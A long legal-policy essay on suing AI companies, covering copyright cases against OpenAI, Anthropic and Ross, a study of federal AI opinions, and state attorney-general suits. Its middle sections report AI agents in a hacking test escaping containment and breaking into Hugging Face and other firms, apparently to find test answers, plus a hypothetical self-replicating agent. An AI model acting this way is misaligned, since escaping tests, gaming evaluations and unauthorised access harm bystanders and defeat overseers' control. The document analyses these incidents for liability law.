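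Some rulings still apply after a company releases a new model. Whether a company may copy a newspaper to train a model, for example, is much the same question for GPT-5 as for GPT-4. Delay is a bigger problem for negligence suits about safety because the company may have replaced the model long before a jury examines its safeguards, as Ball pointed out.

The Ross case shows how dated a ruling can become. Ross Intelligence built a search tool for lawyers and trained it with the help of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write. Judge Stephanos Bibas mostly left the case for a jury in 2023, then changed his mind and ruled against Ross on 11 February 2025. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* calls this the first American decision on whether using copyrighted works as AI training data is fair use. *Thomson Reuters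 v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), on the law professor Matthew Sag's website, notes that Ross was already bankrupt. The appeal court agreed with Bibas in September 2026, more than six years after the suit began. It added that Ross's tool could not generate new text, which set the case apart from those about chatbots.

Courts can move faster, though. Bartz and the Times' suit raise the same question about training, and Judge William Alsup answered it in Bartz in ten months. His case was simpler, with one developer and a few authors. By April 2025, the Times' case was part of a group of about a dozen, and the two sides have fought over the records of millions of chatbot conversations. The law also changed during the case. In June 2026, OpenAI said that a new Supreme Court decision ruled out one of the publishers' claims (Clough, 2026, *OpenAI Says High Court Curbed Some News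 Org IP Claims*). But Alsup also set a much tighter timetable, with a trial due in December 2025, and other judges could do the same.

Courts can also act quickly when someone faces immediate harm. Wilf-Townsend mentions that Anthropic won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, after the Defense Department labelled it a supply chain risk. Most injured people can't get such an order, because a judge will usually assume that money can compensate them later.

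Suits in other countries may be no faster. Canadian news publishers sued OpenAI in 2024, but Ontario's appeal court did not confirm that the province's courts could hear the case until November 2026, as Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala's *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026) explains. No Canadian judge has yet ruled on the copying itself.

### What delay does to the result

Some events since May 2026 fit Wilf-Townsend's prediction that judges will avoid hurting a large industry. On 1 September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026) quotes the department's view that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm" and that a ruling for the publishers would hinder American prosperity. In 2023 the department would have had a smaller industry to point to. The appeal court that ruled against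 Ross put little investment at risk, because the company was bankrupt. Alsup spared training and penalised only the pirated copies, which cost Anthropic a sum it could pay.

But waiting has helped the publishers too. Discovery gave them internal documents that became public in September 2026. In one, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from the company's products. Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* also reports that, by Microsoft's figures, its Copilot chatbot had click-through rates to the Times' and Daily News' sites 83 to 93 per cent lower than its ordinary search engine did. The publishers can use both to argue that chatbots replace their articles. In the meantime, AI companies have signed licensing deals with publishers, which helps the Times show that its articles have a price as training data. In Ross, the appeal court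 counted damage to a developing market for such licences against the defendant.

Kadrey v. Meta shows the risk of deciding a case with too little evidence. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta partly because the thirteen authors suing it offered no meaningful evidence that AI-written books would flood the market. He added that such copying would often be illegal and that companies would generally need to pay. A quick ruling may therefore clear a company only because nobody has yet measured the harm. Wilf-Townsend accepts that judges have good reasons to want more information, but he thinks they give too little weight to speed.

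Bartz is the best evidence that a suit can be quick and effective. The settlement pays about $3,000 per book, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of more than 482,000 books by July 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). Alsup also gave other developers guidance they could use immediately when he found that scanning books the company had bought was fair use but downloading them from pirate sites to keep was not.

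The writers who sued Anthropic had two advantages that people injured by unsafe AI usually lack. First, copyright law sets damages for each work, so they didn't have to prove what they had lost, and Anthropic faced possible damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Second, Alsup could tell that the books were pirated without understanding how a language model works, while few questions in the suits over deaths are that simple.

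### Which harms reach a federal judge

In *Visible to the Court*, a University of Washington study, Yu and Hutson (2026) looked at what AI disputes in federal courts are about. They searched a government archive of federal court opinions (judges' written explanations of their rulings) up to 25 April 2026 and found 727 that mentioned artificial intelligence in their first ten pages. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central, leaving 559.

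The researchers developed their categories by reading random batches of ten opinions and comparing notes, then had GPT-5 classify the rest. When two people checked another 50 opinions by hand, the agreement score was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Subject of the opinion | Number |
|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings, such as filings written with a chatbot | 217 |
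| Intellectual property | 135 |
| Consumer protection | 86 |
| Data protection | 43 |
| Harmful conduct, including negligence | 38 |
| Discrimination and fairness | 22 |
| Competition between companies | 18 |

Of the 342 opinions that are not about AI in legal proceedings, only one in nine is about harmful conduct. Even that category includes a company's complaint that it wasn't paid for its AI service. Just 44 of the 342 involved generative AI, which includes chatbots and image generators.

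Yu and Hutson then compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse. About 26 per cent of the incidents concerned the safety, failures or limitations of AI systems, a category with no clear counterpart among the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance made up about 15 per cent of incidents but only 4 per cent of opinions. Intellectual property accounted for 24 per cent of opinions and almost no incidents. They conclude that outcomes in federal court depend more on which harms fit existing statutes than on where AI causes harm.

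In Force v. Facebook, victims of terrorist attacks alleged that Facebook's algorithm had recommended content linked to the attackers. The appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claims, so it never had to decide whether the algorithm had done any harm. In contrast, an Illinois law lets people sue companies that collect data about their faces without consent, and suits under it recur throughout the data protection category.

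The comparison only partly supports the conclusion. The study classified opinions by subject and by who was suing whom, but it didn't measure who won or how many claims failed because no statute covered them. Reported incidents are also a rough guide to actual harm, since some kinds get far more press coverage than others. The study covers only federal courts, so it excludes the 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, which are in a California state court. It also omits claims that settled before a judge wrote an opinion.

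Still, the gap is a serious problem for anyone who expects lawsuits to improve AI safety in general. If an engineer stops a model just before it causes a disaster, there is normally no injured person who can sue, and faster judges would not change that.

### Three kinds of expertise

Critics who say judges lack expertise may mean that judges don't understand the technical facts, can't set a good standard for a whole industry, or can't weigh an industry's benefits to society against its harms. Courts have much better tools for understanding technical facts than for the other two tasks.

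Each side can hire expert witnesses and question the other side's, and a judge without training in statistics can still notice when an expert can't answer a question. In October 2026 OpenAI told the court in the Times' case that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers can ask how the expert defined "verbatim" and chose the chats, and they can hire their own expert to look for other examples.

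Before a jury hears an expert in federal court, the judge applies the Daubert test, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case. The judge considers whether anyone can test the expert's method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers and whether the field accepts it. This keeps out a lot of bad science, but it can also keep out honest testimony from experts in a young field. Suppose an expert wants to testify that a different training method would have stopped a model from deceiving a patient. There may be no agreed way to test that and no known error rate, and without the testimony the patient may lose the case. Some states have their own rules, including California, where most of the suits over ChatGPT are.

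A federal judge can also appoint a neutral expert, which would reduce the problem of experts working for the side that pays them. Judges rarely do this, and it takes time. In 1996 a judge handling thousands of suits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to examine whether the implants caused diseases of the immune system. They reported in late 1998 that the evidence did not show that the implants did. Dow Corning, one of the main manufacturers, had gone bankrupt in 1995, the year before the scientists were appointed.

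Judges can decide some facts without an expert. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports that Bibas compared the headnotes with Ross's training material himself because, as a lawyer and judge, he was an ordinary user of headnotes. In the OpenAI litigation, Judge Sidney Stein read about a dozen pages of chatbot summaries and found them too different from the original articles to infringe, according to Diab (2026), in *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries*. Judges are good at comparing texts but can't inspect a neural network in the same way, though at present even its developers can only partly explain what it is doing.

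Setting a standard for a whole industry is harder. Expert witnesses can tell a jury what rival companies do, and a neutral expert could describe the best current practice. Under the Daubert test, a judge can stop a witness from presenting a personal opinion as an accepted standard. But a jury still decides only whether one company was careful enough at one time, and the next jury can disagree. Judges can disagree too. Alsup and Chhabria, who sat in the same federal district, ruled within two days of each other in June 2025. Alsup ruled that a developer could train on books it had bought, while Chhabria wrote that doing so would often be illegal.

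Frazier and Thierer's plan to have industry groups write the standards would make the standards more consistent, but the groups might set them too low. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radio to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable anyway because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. The judges didn't need technical expertise in radios to reach that decision.

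Experts are least useful for weighing social costs. An economist can estimate how many subscribers the Times lost to ChatGPT, but no expert, even a neutral one, can prove how much lost journalism a better chatbot is worth. Judges can use the Daubert test to assess the economist's method, but not to decide that trade-off. This is why many critics want elected officials to decide it.

Courts can hear from people and groups outside a case through written arguments called amicus briefs. Stein accepted 56 of them on 6 November 2026, according to Hendrix (2026), *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The economist Joseph Stiglitz joined one for the publishers, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed one for OpenAI and Microsoft. The foundation behind Wikipedia supported neither side. It argued that training was probably fair use but that fetching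 web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers probably was not, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. This is a useful distinction that neither side had much reason to offer. But nobody cross-examines the people who write these briefs, and a judge has no good way to tell how many people share their views.

Strict liability would require less expertise from courts, because they would no longer have to decide which precautions were reasonable. Much of the worry about inexpert judges is therefore an objection to negligence law. But strict liability wouldn't make causation easier to prove, and causation may be the hardest question in the suits over deaths.

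### Whether agencies would do better

Critics often compare real courts with an ideal regulator. In the 1984 version of his article on liability and regulation, Shavell compared the two systems on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that society had chosen between them in a broadly sensible way, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability.

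A developer usually knows more about its own model than any official or judge, which favours liability over regulation. But an agency can employ engineers and inspect every developer, while a judge sees one company's files and then moves on to an unrelated case. Developers also differ in their ability to pay. Anthropic could afford $1.5 billion, but Ross was bankrupt before the ruling against it. The chance of a suit varies widely too, because authors can look up whether a company used their books, while a rejected job applicant may never learn that an algorithm was responsible.

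The cost of running the system is harder to judge. Courts cost nothing extra until someone sues, whereas an agency has to inspect safe companies as well as dangerous ones. But a single suit can grow very large. A brief OpenAI filed on 23 October 2026 was document number 2,207 in the combined copyright cases. If a hundred other suits raise the same question, an agency that could settle it once would be much cheaper.

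The US Copyright Office is the federal government's expert on copyright, and it was not much faster or clearer than the courts. It began studying AI in early 2023 and published its report on training in May 2025, six weeks before the decisions in Bartz and Kadrey. It concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. The report is not binding, and the Office had not issued a final version by November 2026. An agency with the power to make binding rules might have been more decisive, but its rules would probably have faced years of court challenges.

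Agencies also depend on political support. The White House dismissed the head of the Copyright Office the day after the report appeared, and she challenged the dismissal in court. According to a group of House Democrats, the Justice Department backed OpenAI in September 2026 without first consulting the Copyright Office or the patent office. Boursorama's *Des députés démocrates examinent le dossier*, a translated Reuters report, says that twelve of them demanded an explanation in November. Wilf-Townsend himself doubts that Congress or the executive branch is in good shape to take over from the courts, and expects the Supreme Court to weaken independent agencies further.

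The objection that courts are too slow is a better argument for clearer laws than for keeping AI companies out of court. A statute that sets out what a developer must do, and what it owes if it doesn't, would leave judges with less to work out and let companies know the rules before they invest. But someone still has to enforce the statute, and officials may not want to. The Times didn't need the government's permission to sue OpenAI, and its case continued after the government took OpenAI's side.

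## The press after AI agents broke into other companies in 2026

The Times had the money and the will to sue OpenAI. In July 2026 another company, Hugging Face, developed a serious grievance against OpenAI but decided not to sue.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards relaxed, when the models escaped the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the break-in involved about 700 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own models five days later. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues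 OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with tests of this kind, and Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models or data.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems, also during tests. Two of the three didn't know until Anthropic told them months later, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw*. Meta said one of its models had hacked another company and blamed a mistake by the outside firm running the test. Google admitted that its Gemini system had hacked three companies, according to Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*.

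### From users to bystanders

In June 2026, Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* argued for liability as a way to make AI summaries accurate. It focused on protecting people who read those summaries, and most chatbot lawsuits also concerned users. After July, writers paid more attention to people and companies that had never used the product. Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them* gives hypothetical examples of an AI system that gets into a city's traffic controls and causes car crashes, and one that ruins a bank's records.

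This change removes or weakens several of the companies' defences. OpenAI can say that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, but Hugging Face hadn't used the models that attacked it or agreed to any terms. Section 230 and the First Amendment also help a company much less when its agent has broken into a server than when its chatbot has said something harmful.

Legislators wrote the laws on hacking with people in mind. The main federal one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers those who "intentionally" enter a computer without permission. OpenAI didn't tell its agents to attack Hugging Face, and nobody can sue an agent, because it isn't a legal person. Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* says that if an employee had done the same thing to cheat on an exercise, OpenAI would have had to pay even if it had hired and supervised the employee carefully. No such rule covers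 AI agents, so Hugging Face would have to prove that people at OpenAI were careless.

Weil also considers what would happen if courts did treat agents like employees. A nightclub is liable if its bouncer handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Likewise, a developer would be liable for an agent that used illegal means to finish its assigned task, as in July. The developer would probably not be liable for an agent pursuing a goal it had picked up by accident in training, which is the kind of case safety researchers fear most.

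Under California's AB 316, a company can't escape liability by saying that the AI acted on its own. The company can still argue that it didn't cause the injury or couldn't have foreseen it.

### The case for suing

On 13 August, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* argued that liability gives companies a financial reason to look for risks before they release a system. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that gridlock in Washington left firms like his to act almost as "private attorneys general". He meant they could enforce the law for the public when officials don't. But a firm that takes its fee from the damages needs those damages to be large, so it has little reason to sue over a break-in that exposed five datasets, even if the break-in was an alarming warning.

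The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law, at least if they think AI is socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence while the industry is still working out what counts as reasonable safety practice. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. He told AFP that OpenAI could point to the lack of any precedent, but later defendants could not. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes him as saying that foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". Even OpenAI might struggle to rely on the lack of precedent, because California's attorney general says the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

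Another law professor, Anat Lior, told Axios that a court doesn't always need to understand how an AI system works internally. If a self-driving car runs a red light, the court can infer that somebody was at fault. A court might similarly infer fault when an agent escapes from a test, on the grounds that agents don't normally escape from a properly run one. This inference is sound only if careful companies usually avoid such accidents, and nobody has a long enough record to know whether they do. Four large developers had disclosed break-ins by the autumn, which means either that all four were careless or that reasonable care isn't enough to prevent them.

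Axios also raises the problem of dividing responsibility among the developer, the cloud provider, the company that customised an agent and the user. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI*, the communication scholar Martin Hilbert would trace the human choices behind a system, from its goal and training to its deployment, the user's instructions and later monitoring. OpenAI made nearly all of those choices in the Hugging Face case. Responsibility would be much harder to divide if a small business built an agent on a free model and ran it on rented computers.

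In October the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted an editorial, apparently from the New York Times, that discloses the Times's own suit against OpenAI. The editorial says that lawsuits forced makers of cars, aeroplanes, tobacco and opioids to change how they did business, and that the most important step now is to "start bringing lawsuits". It favours a federal commission to license new models but doesn't expect one soon. It accepts that courts are slow, but treats this as a reason to start early, because judges can't work out how old laws apply to AI until they have actual cases. This is a better answer to Wilf-Townsend than denying the delay, though the first plaintiffs may spend years in court mainly for the benefit of later ones.

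The editorial is less convincing on what hacked companies can do. It says they have "similar recourse" to the families suing over deaths, but a hacked company may have lost little more than the cost of cleaning up. It also describes strict liability as making a company pay even if it did not know about the danger beforehand. Courts normally apply strict liability to well-known dangers such as explosives, and it spares the victim only from having to prove carelessness. The rule might not cover a danger that nobody could have foreseen.

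The law professor Danielle Citron hopes strict liability would make AI companies slow down until they know how to operate safely, or change course if they can't. In *Responsabilidad objetiva para los ejecutivos del sector de la IA*, she recalls making a similar argument 20 years ago about databases of sensitive information, such as home addresses and Social Security numbers. The leaks she feared happened repeatedly, but the law didn't change as she had hoped. She blames public indifference, unimaginative judges and Section 230. This history gives reason to doubt that judges will act now, since the harm in the July break-ins was also unauthorised access to data.

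Citron is encouraged by New Mexico's case against Meta, which led to a $375 million penalty and another $567 million for young people's mental health programmes. But the penalty was for misleading users about safety, so the case is better evidence for letting states sue over deception than for making companies pay even when they were careful.

### Whether the test was abnormally dangerous

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, agrees with Weil that the law should treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous, like blasting. Many courts decide whether an activity qualifies by using a six-factor test from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Judges weigh the factors together and no single one decides the case, although Mondaq presents them as things a victim must prove.

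A court would first ask whether there was a high risk of some harm. Britain's AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs in 122 test sessions, according to Mondaq. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK cautions that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. These figures suggest that agents often do things they shouldn't, but they don't measure how often agents harm anyone.

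The likely harm must also be serious. Hugging Face's losses were limited, though Weil points out that the same escape could have hit critical infrastructure. The type of harm is a bigger obstacle. Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally applied this doctrine to injuries and property damage, not to financial loss and stolen data. The doctrine might therefore help victims of an attack on a power grid but not Hugging Face.

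The next question is whether reasonable care could have eliminated the risk. Weil thinks OpenAI's precautions were not obviously careless. The company had written rules against this sort of conduct, trained its models to follow them and isolated the test, and the agents broke out anyway. The other incidents help his argument less, because Anthropic's and Meta's models got onto the internet through mistakes in setting up the tests, which more care could have prevented. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result" of OpenAI's internal culture. If he is right, a better-run company would have avoided it. A victim can argue both negligence and strict liability, but evidence that the company was careless weakens the claim that reasonable care could not have eliminated the risk.

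Whether the activity is in common usage depends on how the court describes it. Many people now use AI agents for ordinary errands. Axios mentions an Australian user whose agent, told to get him into a full fitness class, allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. If the activity is running an AI agent, it may soon be as common as driving, which courts don't treat as abnormally dangerous. But if it is testing a frontier model's hacking skills with its safeguards relaxed, only a few developers and specialist evaluators do it. Blasting is a useful precedent because very few people set off explosives, even though almost everyone benefits from tunnels and mines.

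OpenAI could object that any activity becomes rare if you describe it in enough detail, and that "with its safeguards relaxed" only alleges carelessness. The narrower description still seems right for the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was running a specialised test rather than an ordinary product. That description would be harder to defend if the fitness class agent caused the harm.

Location matters too, since blasting is more acceptable in a desert than in a city. An isolated test environment is the closest thing to a desert for a dangerous model, but an agent that gets out can reach every computer on the internet. A judge could reasonably count location for either side.

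Finally, the court compares the activity's value with its danger. Developers learn what a model could do if misused by testing its hacking skills, and Weil accepts that relaxing the safeguards may have been reasonable for this purpose. If strict liability made such tests expensive, companies might run fewer of them and release models they understood less well. But strict liability for release as well would give companies a reason to keep testing. The shorter test covers only unavoidable risk and common usage, not value or location, so a victim would have a better chance in a state that uses it.

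A court would probably refuse to apply strict liability to the Hugging Face break-in, mainly because it caused no physical harm and partly because better containment might have prevented it. The argument for strict liability would be much stronger if an agent escaped from a well-run test and disabled a hospital's equipment.

### Tigers, dynamite and early aeroplanes

The October editorial compares an AI company to the owner of a tiger. If the tiger bites a neighbour, the owner is liable however well they trained or guarded it. Weil has used the same comparison, and it is legally accurate, because strict liability also covers wild animals. It is also useful because it shows that training can make something more obedient without making it safe.

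A court would find it harder to say which AI systems are wild than to recognise a tiger, because the same model might give cleaning tips to one person and attack a server for another. The comparison also understates developers' responsibility, since a tiger's owner didn't create its instincts, whereas OpenAI trained its models and chose to relax their safeguards.

A scheme from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center instead compares AI systems to dogs, and sorts them by how risky they are and whether anyone can answer for them. A city's advice chatbot is a Pomeranian, and a system that ranks emergency patients is a pit bull, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*. An openly available model that thousands of developers have copied is more like a fox. Under the traditional American rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if he already knew the dog was dangerous,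 often because it had bitten someone. This fits Calo's view that later defendants will have fewer excuses than OpenAI, but waiting for a first incident is a poor policy if that incident could be catastrophic.

The scheme's last category is the wolf, which is dangerous and has no owner. Lopez describes a hypothetical agent called Lucy that copies itself to a rented server and controls its own money. Nobody has documented such a system. If one appeared and investigators couldn't trace it, a victim would have nobody to sue. Lopez thinks liability can work in the Hugging Face case because the agents belonged to OpenAI.

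AI is useful, so dynamite is a better comparison than a tiger. The law lets specialists keep blasting as long as they pay for the damage, which is close to what Weil wants for AI. But a blast harms only what is near it, so a builder can estimate the worst case and insure against it. An agent can choose its targets and reach them from anywhere, so nobody can estimate its worst case by looking at what is nearby.

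Early aviation may be the closest match, because people hit by falling planes, like Hugging Face, had not chosen the risk. The editorial cites the law professor Bryan Choi's point that lawmakers made early aviation strictly liable. In the 1920s many American states made aircraft owners pay for damage on the ground without proof of negligence. Most returned to negligence as flying became safer and more common. This history therefore supports a temporary statute for AI more than it supports waiting for judges to extend strict liability.

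### The case against wider liability

Opponents of liability often have advice in mind rather than break-ins. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* starts with two people who relied on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, because such suits could deter people from writing about risky subjects. FIRE expects AI developers to react to broad liability in the same way, by blocking useful answers on subjects such as cleaning chemicals.

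This is a serious objection to a claim like Hale's over the bleach. It is much weaker when an agent breaks into a company, and FIRE accepts that an agent's actions may not have the same protection as a wrong answer about a mushroom. A legislature could address FIRE's concern by treating advice and unauthorised actions differently, but a general rule on "AI harm" would cover both.

Dean Ball raised a different objection before the break-ins, in *How Should AI Liability Work?*, published in Hyperdimensional. Like Andreessen Horowitz, he notes that software developers have been hard to sue and relied largely on contracts. He fears that tort liability could bring software's dynamism to "a dramatic halt". A commenter on Hyperdimensional complains that safety advocates "myopically obsess about third party harm" and asks why such harm is so urgent.

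The break-ins partly answer that question, because Hugging Face could not have used a contract to protect itself from OpenAI's agents when it didn't know they were coming. But the known damage was small, and companies can improve without a court order. OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also complained that California had singled it out over a problem every major lab had found. That may be unfair to OpenAI, but it isn't a reason for the victims to bear the losses.

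The editorial quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". A person can hold that view and still support liability, just as someone can accept that blasting will sometimes damage a house and still expect the blaster to pay for the repairs.

The two Common Dreams columns call for possible prosecution of executives as well as compensation. Calo doubts that a criminal case over the break-ins would succeed, because prosecutors would need to show at least recklessness. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues against punishing people without fault, since harm can involve a computing provider, a developer, a deployer and a user. Weil's proposal avoids this problem because a company would owe money even if no one there had committed a crime.

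Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, White House adviser David Sacks and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, agree that AI companies should be liable, according to *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, a New York Times analysis reprinted in The Indian Express. They could still disagree about whether a careful company should pay, which is the main dispute between Calo and Weil.

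Voters also seem to support suing AI companies. In a poll of American voters by the magazine The Argument, 79 per cent said companies "definitely" or "probably" should be legally liable. The magazine's article *We need to be able to sue AI companies* introduces the result with a suicidal teenager, a school shooting and a ruinous investment, so it is mostly about what chatbots say to their users. The poll doesn't show that voters prefer strict liability to negligence.

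### Why Hugging Face hasn't sued

No company that the agents broke into appears to have sued by late November 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that it would not take legal action "at this time". He asked OpenAI to release complete records of what its models had done and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

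He gave CNN his reasons, the Russian site iXBT reported in *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). Hugging Face, with about 200 employees, had neither the resources nor the desire for a long fight with the biggest AI developers, and he thought cooperation mattered more. He would say only that talks with OpenAI about the computing power were going well. If OpenAI agreed, Hugging Face would probably get more than a court would award for the cleanup.

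A suit could also be awkward for Hugging Face, because its own investigation found two flaws in its software that the agents had used, and OpenAI would surely ask about them in discovery. Customers whose data is exposed in a breach can sue both the hacked company and the agent's developer, according to The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*.

In Shavell's model, liability deters less when victims are unlikely to sue. Weil points out that Hugging Face faced unusually few practical obstacles to suing, because OpenAI had identified itself, had published its decision to relax the safeguards and could afford to pay. Other victims may not know whom to blame. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events without identifying the model behind them, and two of Anthropic's three victims had noticed nothing. Companies might also be slower to come forward if disclosure regularly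 led to lawsuits.

On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI, asking a California court to bar the company from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation or causing its agents to do so. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' unauthorised access or deliberately ignored it (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

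LASST is closer to a private attorney general than Clarkson's firm is, because it wants a court order rather than a share of damages. But California's Unfair Competition Law requires it to show a loss of its own. LASST says the incident diverted its work and resources. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, though OpenAI can dispute whether LASST's spending counts. The state's attorney general, who sued OpenAI on 16 November, doesn't have to show such a loss.

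## State attorneys general against OpenAI

By December 2026, ten states had sued OpenAI: Florida on 1 June, eight others on 14 October, and California on 16 November. No court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI broke any of the laws involved.

All ten suits rely at least partly on consumer-protection laws, which states passed mainly to deal with dishonest sellers. The attorneys general want to use these laws to change how OpenAI designs and tests its products, and some want to control which new models it may build.

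### Florida's ten claims

Florida sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally in rural Highlands County. The suit followed a review of ChatGPT logs from the man accused of the Florida State University shooting. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims, including negligence, product liability and public nuisance. It alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters and encouraged suicides while OpenAI advertised it as safe.

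Four of the claims rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, under which a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. Florida cites OpenAI's claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and Altman's description of one model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It also objects to advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm but don't mention that it makes mistakes. The statement about teenagers is probably the most useful to Florida because a court can test it against evidence, whereas judges often dismiss boasts like Altman's as sales talk.

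OpenAI could comply with a ruling on deception by advertising less and adding warnings, without changing ChatGPT. The ban on unfair practices could do more for safety. Florida alleges that offering ChatGPT without adequate safety testing or age checks is itself unfair. If Florida won on that point, OpenAI would have to change the product. But unfairness is harder to prove than deception. Under the test the complaint cites, the injury must be substantial, consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it, and the benefits must not outweigh it. The court would have to weigh ChatGPT's usefulness to millions of people against the harm to some of them, which is the kind of judgment critics least trust courts to make.

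The law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total depends on what counts as one violation. The maximum would be $500,000 if the court counted 50 misleading advertisements, $200 million if it counted 20,000 children under 13 whose data OpenAI had collected unlawfully, and $10 billion if it counted a million misled adults. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 use ChatGPT in the state. The complaint puts OpenAI's value at over $850 billion, so only a penalty based on the number of misled adults would be a serious financial threat.

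### What a state can do that a family cannot

The families of people shot at Florida State have to show a causal link between ChatGPT and the gunman's attack. The state of Florida relies on the same shooting, but its deception claims could succeed even if a jury thought he would have attacked anyway.

A state can also sue over losses that are too small for individual victims to pursue. Suppose 100,000 people each spend $30 on a subscription because of a false claim about accuracy. Together they have lost $3 million, but hardly any of them would hire a lawyer over $30. In Shavell's model, a company takes too little care if its victims are unlikely to sue, and a state can make a suit more likely.

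Attorneys general can demand information before they sue, whereas private plaintiffs usually have to survive a motion to dismiss first. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* reports that, in a separate criminal investigation, the state asked OpenAI for a list of everyone working on ChatGPT and for organisation charts from three dates. The charts could show whether safety staff left or lost authority between those dates. California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued the next month. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI itself told the attorney general's office about more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of its agents. Other developers and safety researchers can learn from that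 figure even if California loses.

### The attempt to move the case to federal court

OpenAI tried to move Florida's suit to federal court. In the chlorine gas example, Hale could sue in federal court because she and the company came from different states. That rule didn't apply to Florida's suit because a state is not a citizen of any state, so OpenAI needed another ground, such as a dispute over federal law. Florida had prepared for this by stating in its complaint that it was suing only under Florida law and disclaiming any federal claim, even though one of its claims accuses OpenAI of collecting children's data in ways that a federal privacy law forbids.

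In July, Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the case, according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026). Judge Aileen Cannon sent the case back to state court in Highlands County. She wrote that the defendants "clearly fail[ed] to satisfy the requirements" for federal jurisdiction, according to *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (Tom's Hardware).

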